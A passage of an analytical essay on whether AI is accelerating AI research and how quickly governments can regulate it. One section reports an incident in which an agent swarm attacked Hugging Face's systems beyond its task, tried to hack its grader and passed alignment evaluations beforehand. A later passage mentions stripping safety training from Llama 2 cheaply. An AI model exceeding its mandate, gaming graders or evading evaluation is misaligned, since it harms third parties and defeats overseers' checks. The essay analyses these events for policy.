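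The speed-up may have a more ordinary explanation. In 2024 the best scores on the Epoch index began to rise almost twice as fast as before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), argues that the 2024 jump came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their progress also sped up about twofold. Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same methods later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's jump, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

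This explanation fits the public figures well. It would account for the lower estimate across all developers, and it agrees with METR's view that something besides AI contributed in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's judgement that AI is mainly responsible for the current pace, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgement.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A newer measurement looks more dramatic. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November OpenAI published the loss on text from its own codebase for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about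 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At those rates, six months of the new trend reduce the loss by more than the three years before it did.

The bend in the loss curve could have a one-time cause, so it doesn't establish that AI research now goes seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes such a cause, which its pseudonymous author calls the null hypothesis to beat. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and Greg Brockman described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that fixes an old problem, applies a backlog of human ideas and has plenty of unused compute would produce this kind of bend. If so, the loss should return to a gentler slope once the backlog is gone, and another year of data would show whether it does.

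Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on the later reinforcement-learning stage, where models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on development. Broader indices of capability do not show the same break. In a lightly reviewed note on 5 December, METR researchers offered the hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain the mismatch (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). For now, the sevenfold figure is good evidence that something changed at OpenAI, but weak evidence that AI caused the change.

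### The feedback loop, and what could damp it

If AI speeds up research, whether superintelligence soon follows depends on what happens when that research produces better AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides this feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He treats the question of how soon AI will fully automate research separately, because full automation could arrive early without causing an intelligence explosion.

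Suppose, for illustration, that the first round of AI improvement takes six months. If each later round takes 70% as long as the one before, four rounds take about 15 months, and any number of rounds would fit into 20 months. Physical limits would break that pattern well before then, but a great deal could happen first. If each round instead takes 10% longer than the last, because the problems get harder faster than the researchers get better, four rounds take about 28 months. Either pattern is possible even if AI does all of the research.

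In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration METR found compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She takes this possibility seriously, and her argument depends on how much faster the researchers must already be working.

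1. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. AI research labour speeds up only the algorithms.
2. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must therefore improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. The factor is 2.5 if algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, and 3 if the two contributed equally. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
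3. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so the labour must grow by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes today's figure up to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12. Cotra compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

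Anyone who can't believe that each researcher at Anthropic does ten days' work in a day has a reason to doubt the premise it follows from, that AI by itself doubled the pace. Informal reports from staff are a weak check, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

Scarce compute could damp the loop. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. He borrows a model in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In that model, labour alone must grow about 3.5-fold to double the pace. If compute grows in step with labour, both need only double, and a large part of the gain comes from the added compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less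 than half of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's finding does not settle the matter because it concerns the compute used to train a finished model, which is different from the compute researchers use to try out ideas.

If Tadepalli is right, the loop needs chips as well as clever models, and nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a program. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up already rules out the strongest views about bottlenecks, in which extra labour hardly helps. It does not rule out a limit that takes effect somewhat later. Some better algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers would need bigger data centres to find them. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but the analysis behind this is also largely redacted.

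Diminishing returns also slow progress. A laboratory used to offset them by hiring people and buying chips at a steady rate. At the new pace, it needs labour to grow faster than hiring allows, so AI must improve enough to contribute more each month just to keep the speed-up constant.

Some tasks may also resist automation. When Claude began to write most of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of a job instantly and people do the remaining 20% at their old speed, the whole job goes only five times as fast. At 95% it goes twenty times as fast, and at 100% the limit disappears. A laboratory could therefore seem stuck on human review for a long time, then speed up abruptly once AI could do the last few tasks or managers stopped reviewing. This makes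 it hard to tell from today's bottlenecks how close full automation is.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The measurements cover what AI systems can do, not whether they would do harm. On that question, the evidence that has most influenced the debate comes from the July incident. During a test, a swarm of about a thousand OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to, and according to Amodei the targets had no connection with the task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

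The incident is good evidence that misaligned behaviour can occur on a large scale outside the laboratory, and that current tests can miss it beforehand. Kokotajlo says the agents knew their actions were out of scope, although they had apparently gone through some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations. The incident was probably not isolated. Kokotajlo told the senators that there had been several rogue swarms, and that METR could investigate only one of them, with six days on the premises. Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

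It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. An attack on a grader looks like an attempt to cheat for a good score, which is far from a plan to take power, although Christiano worries that the one grows into the other. Breaking into one company is also much easier than keeping control of computers across the internet while their owners try to get them back. For Amodei's forecast to come true, the agents would have to become far more capable within months, while alignment did not improve and defences did not get much stronger. The first is likely. The other two are less certain, partly because defenders can also use better models, and partly because the incident frightened the companies into working on this problem.

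### How the forecasters have done before

A forecaster's record helps somewhat in judging how far to trust the next forecast, though the records here are short. In March 2025 Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI might write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Neither happened on time among programmers worldwide. The forecast has since come close to true at the leading AI companies, where AI wrote almost all of the code by September 2026, according to Kokotajlo's Senate testimony. Amodei was right about the direction of the change, but he expected it too early and too widely. If his botnet forecast is wrong in a similar way, the botnet would arrive in 2028 and only some networks would be vulnerable to it.

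Kokotajlo is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario he and several colleagues published in April 2025, in which AI automates AI research during 2027. By November 2025 he thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and gave "around 2030" as his rough date for human-level general AI. A year later the evidence again pointed to faster progress. Mowshowitz judges the twofold speed-up at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. His comparison depends on METR's estimate, so it is not independent confirmation.

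Christiano has underestimated AI progress before. In 2022 he gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Events with an 8% chance sometimes happen, so this hardly proves him a bad forecaster, but it is evidence against the idea that he habitually expects too much too soon.

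Several people who study the question full time also expected less than METR found. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team did not expect a substantial one. So recent errors in forecasting the pace of AI research have mostly been underestimates. It is too early to judge these forecasters' record on harm, because none of the dates they gave for a catastrophe has arrived.

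### The case that institutions set the pace

Serious sceptics no longer deny that AI is improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call the technology transformative and expect its capabilities to keep growing fast. They argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take the possibility of automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They also want institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

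History offers a good deal of support for this. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier used the example of electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electricity. Similarly, however good a diagnostic model becomes, a hospital that buys it still has to settle who is liable for its mistakes.

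The argument is strongest for effects that need somebody's permission, such as changes in employment or medicine. It is much weaker for attacks, because attackers don't need an institution's approval. Slow institutions even make attacks easier, since they take months to repair known weaknesses. AI companies also adopt their own tools unusually quickly, so research inside them could speed up while the rest of the economy barely changed. Kapoor and his colleagues can reply that attackers face obstacles too and that the right response to attacks is resilience. That is a reason to start strengthening defences now, so their position is closer to that of people who warn of deadlines than either side tends to admit.

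They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, found such a gap when it tried recent models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had difficulty picking out the important findings.

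This matters for the loop in two ways. First, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index but differed by 17 points on real work, so a given rise in the index may bring a larger or smaller improvement in research ability. METR's figure of 1.9 is based on a version of that index. Second, the models preferred their own output to better work by humans. A system that cannot recognize when other research is better than its own is poorly suited to running a laboratory unsupervised, even if it writes code quickly.

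On the other hand, this was one small organisation's work, and "as good as our staff" is a demanding standard for systems that could barely attempt such tasks two years earlier. A model can be useful in large numbers without matching a good employee. A single test also cannot show how quickly scores are rising, which matters too. If next year's models score 95% on the same tasks, this result will look like an early point in a continuing rise. Kapoor and his colleagues will have been right about the chasm between benchmarks and practical work if scores on these tasks stay in the eighties while benchmark scores climb.

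### One year, three years and ten

The forecasts are more informative about the next three years than about the next one. Kokotajlo's 50% covers the 27 months from his testimony to the end of 2028, and he did not divide it into shorter periods. The table shows what it would imply for other periods under different assumptions about how the risk is spread over time, but those figures are not his.

| Assumption | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
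|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance every month | 27% | 60% | 95% |
| Monthly chance rises steadily from zero | 13% | 71% | almost 100% |
| Same chance every month, but a 30% chance that current methods never get there | 30% | 57% | 70% |

On Kokotajlo's view, the chance of fully automated AI research is between an eighth and a third by September 2027, and better than even within three years. The ten-year column depends almost entirely on whether current methods can achieve this, and a year of faster progress at one company does not establish that they can. Someone who gives more weight to compute limits or Epoch AI's results than he does would lower all of these numbers. But they would have to be very confident that bottlenecks will slow progress to put the one-year figure close to zero, since METR looked for bottlenecks inside Anthropic and found no obvious ones.

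A catastrophe caused by superintelligence is less likely within a year than automated research is, because it also requires the loop to run fast afterwards and the resulting systems to be both misaligned and able to defeat human resistance. Even if each of those two steps had an even chance, which is a pessimistic assumption, the 27% chance of automated research would imply only about a 7% chance of catastrophe. That is still an enormous risk by the standards of aviation or nuclear power. It is enough to support the premise that a serious danger *may* arrive in time to matter, though not the claim that disaster is probably a year away, which neither Kokotajlo nor Christiano made.

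Large-scale cyber damage does not need the whole chain, which makes it the most credible of the four dangers for 2027. It is also the most likely to be repairable, although a botnet that nobody could remove would be an exception. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) contains the most direct outside judgement on the near term. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The finding of low risk does not cover any models developed in the almost five months since. Anthropic's recent share prospectus says the company "may imminently meet" a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, and Cotra thinks it already has.

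## How long rules take, which options expire, and what waiting buys

A danger that may arrive within a year or two gives governments a deadline only if useful rules take about that long to come into force and a late rule could not make up for the loss. These conditions are easier to check than a forecast of when the danger will arrive, because governments have made many rules and the dates are public.

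Strictly, the policy delay starts when a government decides to act, but governments seldom announce that decision. The date of the formal proposal is a workable substitute, though it leaves out the drafting time and so makes most measures look a little quicker than they were.

### From proposal to effect

Some of the heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act are scheduled to start more than seven years after the European Commission proposed it. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the EU enacted it in June 2024, and its duties have taken effect in stages since February 2025. The heaviest duties, which cover "high-risk" systems such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's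 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU can move much faster when it adds a narrow rule to an existing law. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and legislators added a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), about a year after the Omnibus was proposed.

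American states have also been quicker, partly because their laws require less. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that resemble existing company practice became law. California's governor vetoed the strict SB 1047 in September 2024. Its sponsor introduced a milder bill, SB 53, in January 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred companies from releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the governor's amendments removed that ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Even the weakened law does not take effect until January 2027.

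Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Illinois is the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits, but they don't begin until January 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits check whether a developer complies with the law, which falls short of the compulsory model testing that Amodei wants.

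The time treaties take varies much more. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2013 but did not agree to start developing rules until 21 November 2026. Experts have two years to write a text, and nobody has decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, entered into force 25 months after negotiations began in December 1986. But scientists had published the first warning in 1974, and diplomats already had a framework convention to build on. A handful of companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no safer product to sell instead.

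Governments act fastest after a disaster, or when they use powers they already have. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened police and surveillance powers, within 45 days of the 11 September 2001 attacks. It passed the 2008 bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury asked for the money. Both laws mainly gave money or wider powers to existing departments, so neither depended on first setting up a new inspectorate.

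The Trump administration took about two months to respond to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave a limited group access to the model in April 2026, and the White House considered requiring a government review before companies release such models. The order it issued in June made the review voluntary. According to CSIS, the White House also issued an export directive on 12 June that blocked people who are not American citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

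A rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, which saves months. The decision to issue this one took longer, since the Commerce Department had asked for comments on the remote access loophole in October 2023.

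| Measure | Clock starts | Takes effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | 2013, talks | Late 2028 at the earliest | 15 years or more |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | April 2021, proposal | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6½ to 7¼ years |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986, negotiations | January 1989 | 25 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025, introduction | January 2027 | 22 months |
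| EU ban on nudification apps | November 2025, proposal of the amendment | December 2026 | Just over 12 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025, introduction | January 2026 | 12 months |
| US order on voluntary model review | April 2026, limited release of Mythos | June 2026 | 2 months |
| Patriot Act | September 2001, the attacks | October 2001 | 6 weeks |

An executive order, an export rule, an amendment to an existing law or a state disclosure law can be completed within a year. A new licensing system with its own inspectors, or a treaty negotiated from scratch, would probably take longer. Legislatures can easily pass emergency statutes within a year, but they usually do so after the harm has occurred, which is too late if the first case is irreparable.

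When the government acts quickly, it can also reverse itself quickly. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring AI developers to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule before the rule was final, and the government abandoned the rule.

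The table also suggests shortening the policy delay, a remedy that warnings about deadlines tend to leave out. In the earlier example, where the danger has an even chance of arriving within 24 months, a rule that takes 22 months has a 47% chance of coming too late, compared with 29% for one that takes 12 months. Cutting ten months from the procedure reduces the risk exactly as much as starting ten months sooner.

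### The bills in Congress

By September 2026 members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Congress has not passed a law on frontier safety. The broadest bill is Obernolte and Trahan's. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks that address catastrophic risk and would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (4 June 2026).

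Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes the main alternatives as of mid-September. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The states had dropped that idea after SB 1047. Klobuchar and Thune had not released the text of their bill, and Thune was unsure it would make any progress.

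A shortage of time explains only part of this, because Congress would have disagreed even if it had sat all year. Obernolte and Trahan lost support among safety advocates and some Democrats because of the override of state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed giving up state laws for a weak federal standard. Several Republicans wanted industry to lead, and Trump called the whole issue a "hoax".

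The election changed who will control the agenda. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) report in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that more than half of midterm voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In a letter on 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) complained that the Senate was acting too slowly, asked the candidates for Democratic leader for a "day-one plan", and suggested a select committee and possibly a ban on recursive self-improvement. One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan for compulsory independent evaluation, liability for developers and a joint committee, as Giella (2026) describes in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*.

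Hickenlooper expects the Democrats to hold at most 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to end debate on a bill and at least eleven to override a veto. If a bill became law by July 2027 and gave developers 18 months to prepare, as Illinois did, audits would begin in January 2029. The period in which Kokotajlo sees a 50% chance of fully automated AI research would already have ended.

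### Options that expire

The harm from acting late depends on what a government can no longer do afterwards. People who say the window is closing are usually thinking of open weights, chips, training runs or the industry's political power, which differ a good deal in how much a government can still do later.

Once a model's weights are public, the option of restricting access to that model is gone. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. People can often remove a published model's safeguards too. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

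For the policy as a whole, though, the loss is gradual. A government that acts a year late can't recall that year's models, but it can still restrict the next release and regulate the companies that host the old ones. The old models also become less useful to attackers as defenders get better ones. Acting a year late would be disastrous only if one of that year's models could cause irreparable harm.

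Chips spread gradually, and a government can regain some of the control it loses. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, chips sold before a control takes effect make up half of the stock a year later and an eighth after three years. So a late control can still come to cover most of the stock, but only until a rival learns to make chips as good as those from the countries imposing it. Some options expire sooner. For example, manufacturers would find it hard to add a secure way to check a chip's location after they have sold it.

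Training runs are a more serious case, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so the comparison makes DeepSeek's model look cheaper than it was. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the worry that such rules miss smaller models that gain concerning abilities through more efficient training.

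The newer state laws have a similar problem. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan has since written that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. Those models appear to fall outside the definition, although their developer may still owe the states a safety framework. Illinois will therefore begin its audits with a threshold that was already out of date when its governor signed the law.

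*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become roughly six times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4.6 × 10²³ in three years. If inspectors can detect only runs above 10²⁴ operations, they can police that ability for about two and a half years (log 100 / log 6). After that, they can no longer police it at all. They may still be able to police the frontier, because companies use better algorithms to train stronger models in large data centres as well as to save money. Limits on compute are therefore better suited to preventing the first superintelligent system than to keeping an older, dangerous ability scarce.

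The evidence on political entrenchment is mixed. Industry pressure preceded the veto of SB 1047, and California and New York both considered requiring outside evaluations, then dropped the requirement. In 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from AI investors and executives, chose as its first target a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. But Illinois passed its audit requirement in 2026, when AI companies were much richer than in 2024. The companies also disagree with one another, and Amodei has promised substantial money to support compulsory testing.

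A rich industry can delay regulation for decades without making it impossible. The US surgeon general reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco 45 years later, in 2009. If AI regulation took that long, its eventual passage would do little to make up for the harm done in the meantime.

### What early rules get wrong

Lawmakers who act early face the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In his account, late changes are slow and expensive because factories, habits and other technologies have come to depend on the original design. He advised governments to prefer decisions that they can correct quickly and cheaply if they turn out to be wrong, rather than waiting or trying to forecast better.

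Statutes often fail that test. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with digital copying at home, but Winter and Bullock point out that personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. If California's governor had signed SB 1047, lawmakers would have needed a new bill to replace its cost threshold. Congress is slower still, and enacted only 27 laws in 2023. For the same reason, Winter and Bullock oppose a broad federal override of state AI laws before Congress has its own rules. Congress would probably not reverse an override meant to keep AI free of regulation, so the override would close off options.

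Economists have a more exact version of the case for waiting. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that could not be restored afterward. If society leaves the area alone, it can still choose either option later, and it may learn something that helps it choose. The value of being able to use that knowledge is the option value of delay, and it means a planner should develop less than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits would suggest.

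Either side of the AI debate can use this argument. It supports restraint if publishing a model's weights is irreversible, like flooding the valley, but it also supports delaying a statute if Congress would never repeal it. Knowing that one choice is irreversible therefore settles little until we know which other choices are irreversible and how much people will learn by waiting.

Suppose a strict rule is worth 60 if a danger is real and loses 4 a year in benefits for ten years if it is not (the numbers and units are invented). The two cases are equally likely, and everyone will know in a year which is true. If Congress can never repeal the rule, passing it now has an expected value of 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. Waiting a year and passing it only if the danger is real has an expected value of 0.5 × 60 = 30, if nothing irreparable happens first.

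Now let *q* be the chance that a real danger strikes during the year of waiting and makes the rule useless. Waiting is then worth 30(1 − *q*), which is more than 10 as long as *q* is below two-thirds. But suppose the rule lapses after a year unless Congress renews it. The loss from a mistaken rule is then only 4, so passing it at once is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 4 = 28, and waiting is better only if *q* is below about 7%. In this example, most of the advantage of waiting came from the original rule being hard to repeal.

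The example favors waiting because it assumes that a year settles the question. But a government that receives no test results or incident reports may know little more at the end of the year than at the start. Disclosure laws therefore make waiting more worthwhile. This fits the view in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

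Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to the technology itself in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology makes many sectors of the economy more productive but may turn out to cause a disaster. Each year without a disaster makes people somewhat more confident that the technology is safe. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back to the old one.

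The best policy in the model is gradual adoption, usually slow at first and then faster. Sectors where a failure would do little harm should generally adopt first. Faster technological growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Private companies adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the harm they cause. A single tax or rule for every sector helps, but it generally isn't the best policy because the risks differ between sectors.

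This is good support for the claim that rapid progress strengthens the case for caution, but it doesn't apply directly to a halt in frontier development, because the model covers how widely people use a technology and includes no rival country that adopts faster. In the model's basic form, people also learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they learn mainly through use, as software companies often do, slower adoption also slows learning.

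### Building capacity now and binding later

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate AI before deciding how strict to be, an approach they call "radical optionality". They assume that nobody can yet predict AI's risks well, that a competent regulator takes years to build, and that AI has a real chance of changing society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did. They therefore want governments to collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, pay for testing and hire experts. The approach is "radical" in its spending, since they would commit almost any amount of public money to it while putting very little burden on companies.

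Winter and Bullock also recommend if-then rules, which legislators pass in advance but bind only when a stated condition is met. For example, a law might forbid developers to release a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon until they have shown that its safeguards work. Legislators would then do the slow political work before the danger is clear, and the rule could bind days after the condition is met. Winter and Bullock would also let an agency update definitions that age quickly, such as "frontier model", without a new statute.

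The first version of the Montreal Protocol only froze some ozone-depleting chemicals and cut others by half, which was not enough to save the ozone layer. But it let the parties tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty each time, and they began to do so in 1990. If the negotiators had insisted on a complete ban in 1987, the treaty would probably have come later or not at all.

An if-then rule needs a clear trigger, and one trigger in frontier AI has already been hard to judge. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July. If specialists with access to the company can't be more certain than that, a law with the same trigger would lead to a long argument in court. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring the developer to prove that it is still below the threshold, but that would be a heavier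 burden than Winter and Bullock have in mind.

Amodei objects instead that the time for preparation has passed. He used to favour measures that preserved options, but now says they "are not enough". Winter and Bullock accept that substantive rules may become necessary once transformative AI is imminent and serious risks are appearing. Since they published in April 2026, the attack on Hugging Face and METR's findings about the pace of research have strengthened the case for binding rules by that standard.

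Schoemaker (2026) objects in *The Politics of Inevitability* that advocates of radical action treat one contestable forecast as settled and ordinary rules as a luxury. That is a fair criticism of some campaigners, but it has less force against Winter and Bullock, whose argument needs only a real possibility that the forecast is right. A stronger objection to their plan comes from the philosopher Floridi, who complains in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that AI governance already has too many urgent declarations and advisory bodies without binding authority. A testing agency that can never stop a release could become another such body.

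A government could also misuse what it builds, which is why Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish the company over a contract negotiation. Testing and hiring are much harder to abuse, though a government that knows more about a company also has more ways to pressure it.

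### Windows that reopen

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explains why a policy window that has closed can open again. A policy can pass only when officials see a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood is favourable. A later crisis can bring these conditions together again, and it mostly benefits proposals that somebody has already written. The Patriot Act passed quickly partly because officials had already drafted many of its provisions, including some that Congress had earlier refused.

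American AI policy has followed this pattern. In 2023 Senate leader Chuck Schumer had public attention and sought support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg think he wasted the chance by doing much of the work in closed meetings, though the lack of an agreed bill probably mattered at least as much. Attention faded, then returned in 2026 with Mythos, the rogue agents and the midterms. Campaigners are now preparing draft laws. On 4 December the Future of Life Institute proposed an *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent testing before companies use or deploy dangerous systems and ban the most dangerous ones.

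Opportunities for international agreement can also return. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* gives the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval arms race after the First World War continued despite reasonable arguments against it, and paused only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships.

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects serious policy on superintelligence to become politically possible only after human-level AI is in wide use, so he wants governments to build up their abilities first. He warns, however, that a shock might come too late for them to do so. In 2001 the United States already had police forces and intelligence agencies that could use new powers within days. According to Winter and Bullock, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing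 body, has about a tenth of the funding of its British counterpart. If a crisis persuaded Congress to require a licence for every frontier model, the centre would first have to hire people able to judge applications, at salaries far below what AI companies pay.

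## What being left behind means, and how that argument runs

A government may act in time and still make its position worse. According to the falling-behind argument, a country that halts AI development alone would do this. People usually state the argument in one sentence, but it has five premises.

1. If one country halts, its rivals carry on.
2. The halted country then loses its lead.
3. Losing the lead would do it grave harm, perhaps permanently.
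4. That harm is worse than the danger the halt would have reduced.
5. No other course would reduce the danger at a lower cost.

The first four premises are enough to reject a unilateral halt. The conclusion that the country should develop AI at full speed also requires the fifth, because pacing or a conditional halt might be better than either extreme. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes another option that might be better, which is to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it.

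### What the advocates fear

The argument is about as old as the call for a pause. In April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter, three witnesses opposed a pause before a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Fox News reported. Josh Lospinoso, chief executive of Shift5, stated the first premise, that "our adversaries would continue development". Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir was more concerned with the third. He feared that China's generative models, which must display "socialist characteristics", would become the world's standard. Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, defended part of the fifth. He thought it "close to impossible" to reach a verifiable international agreement on a pause, which would rule out a mutual halt.

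In September 2026 the columnist Marc Thiessen made a much stronger claim. Thiessen (2026) writes in *The AI danger that matters most?* that during the Cold War the United States could answer a Soviet lead in missiles by producing more of its own. He thinks AI is different, and quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril: "There's such a thing as losing a lead that is never recoverable."

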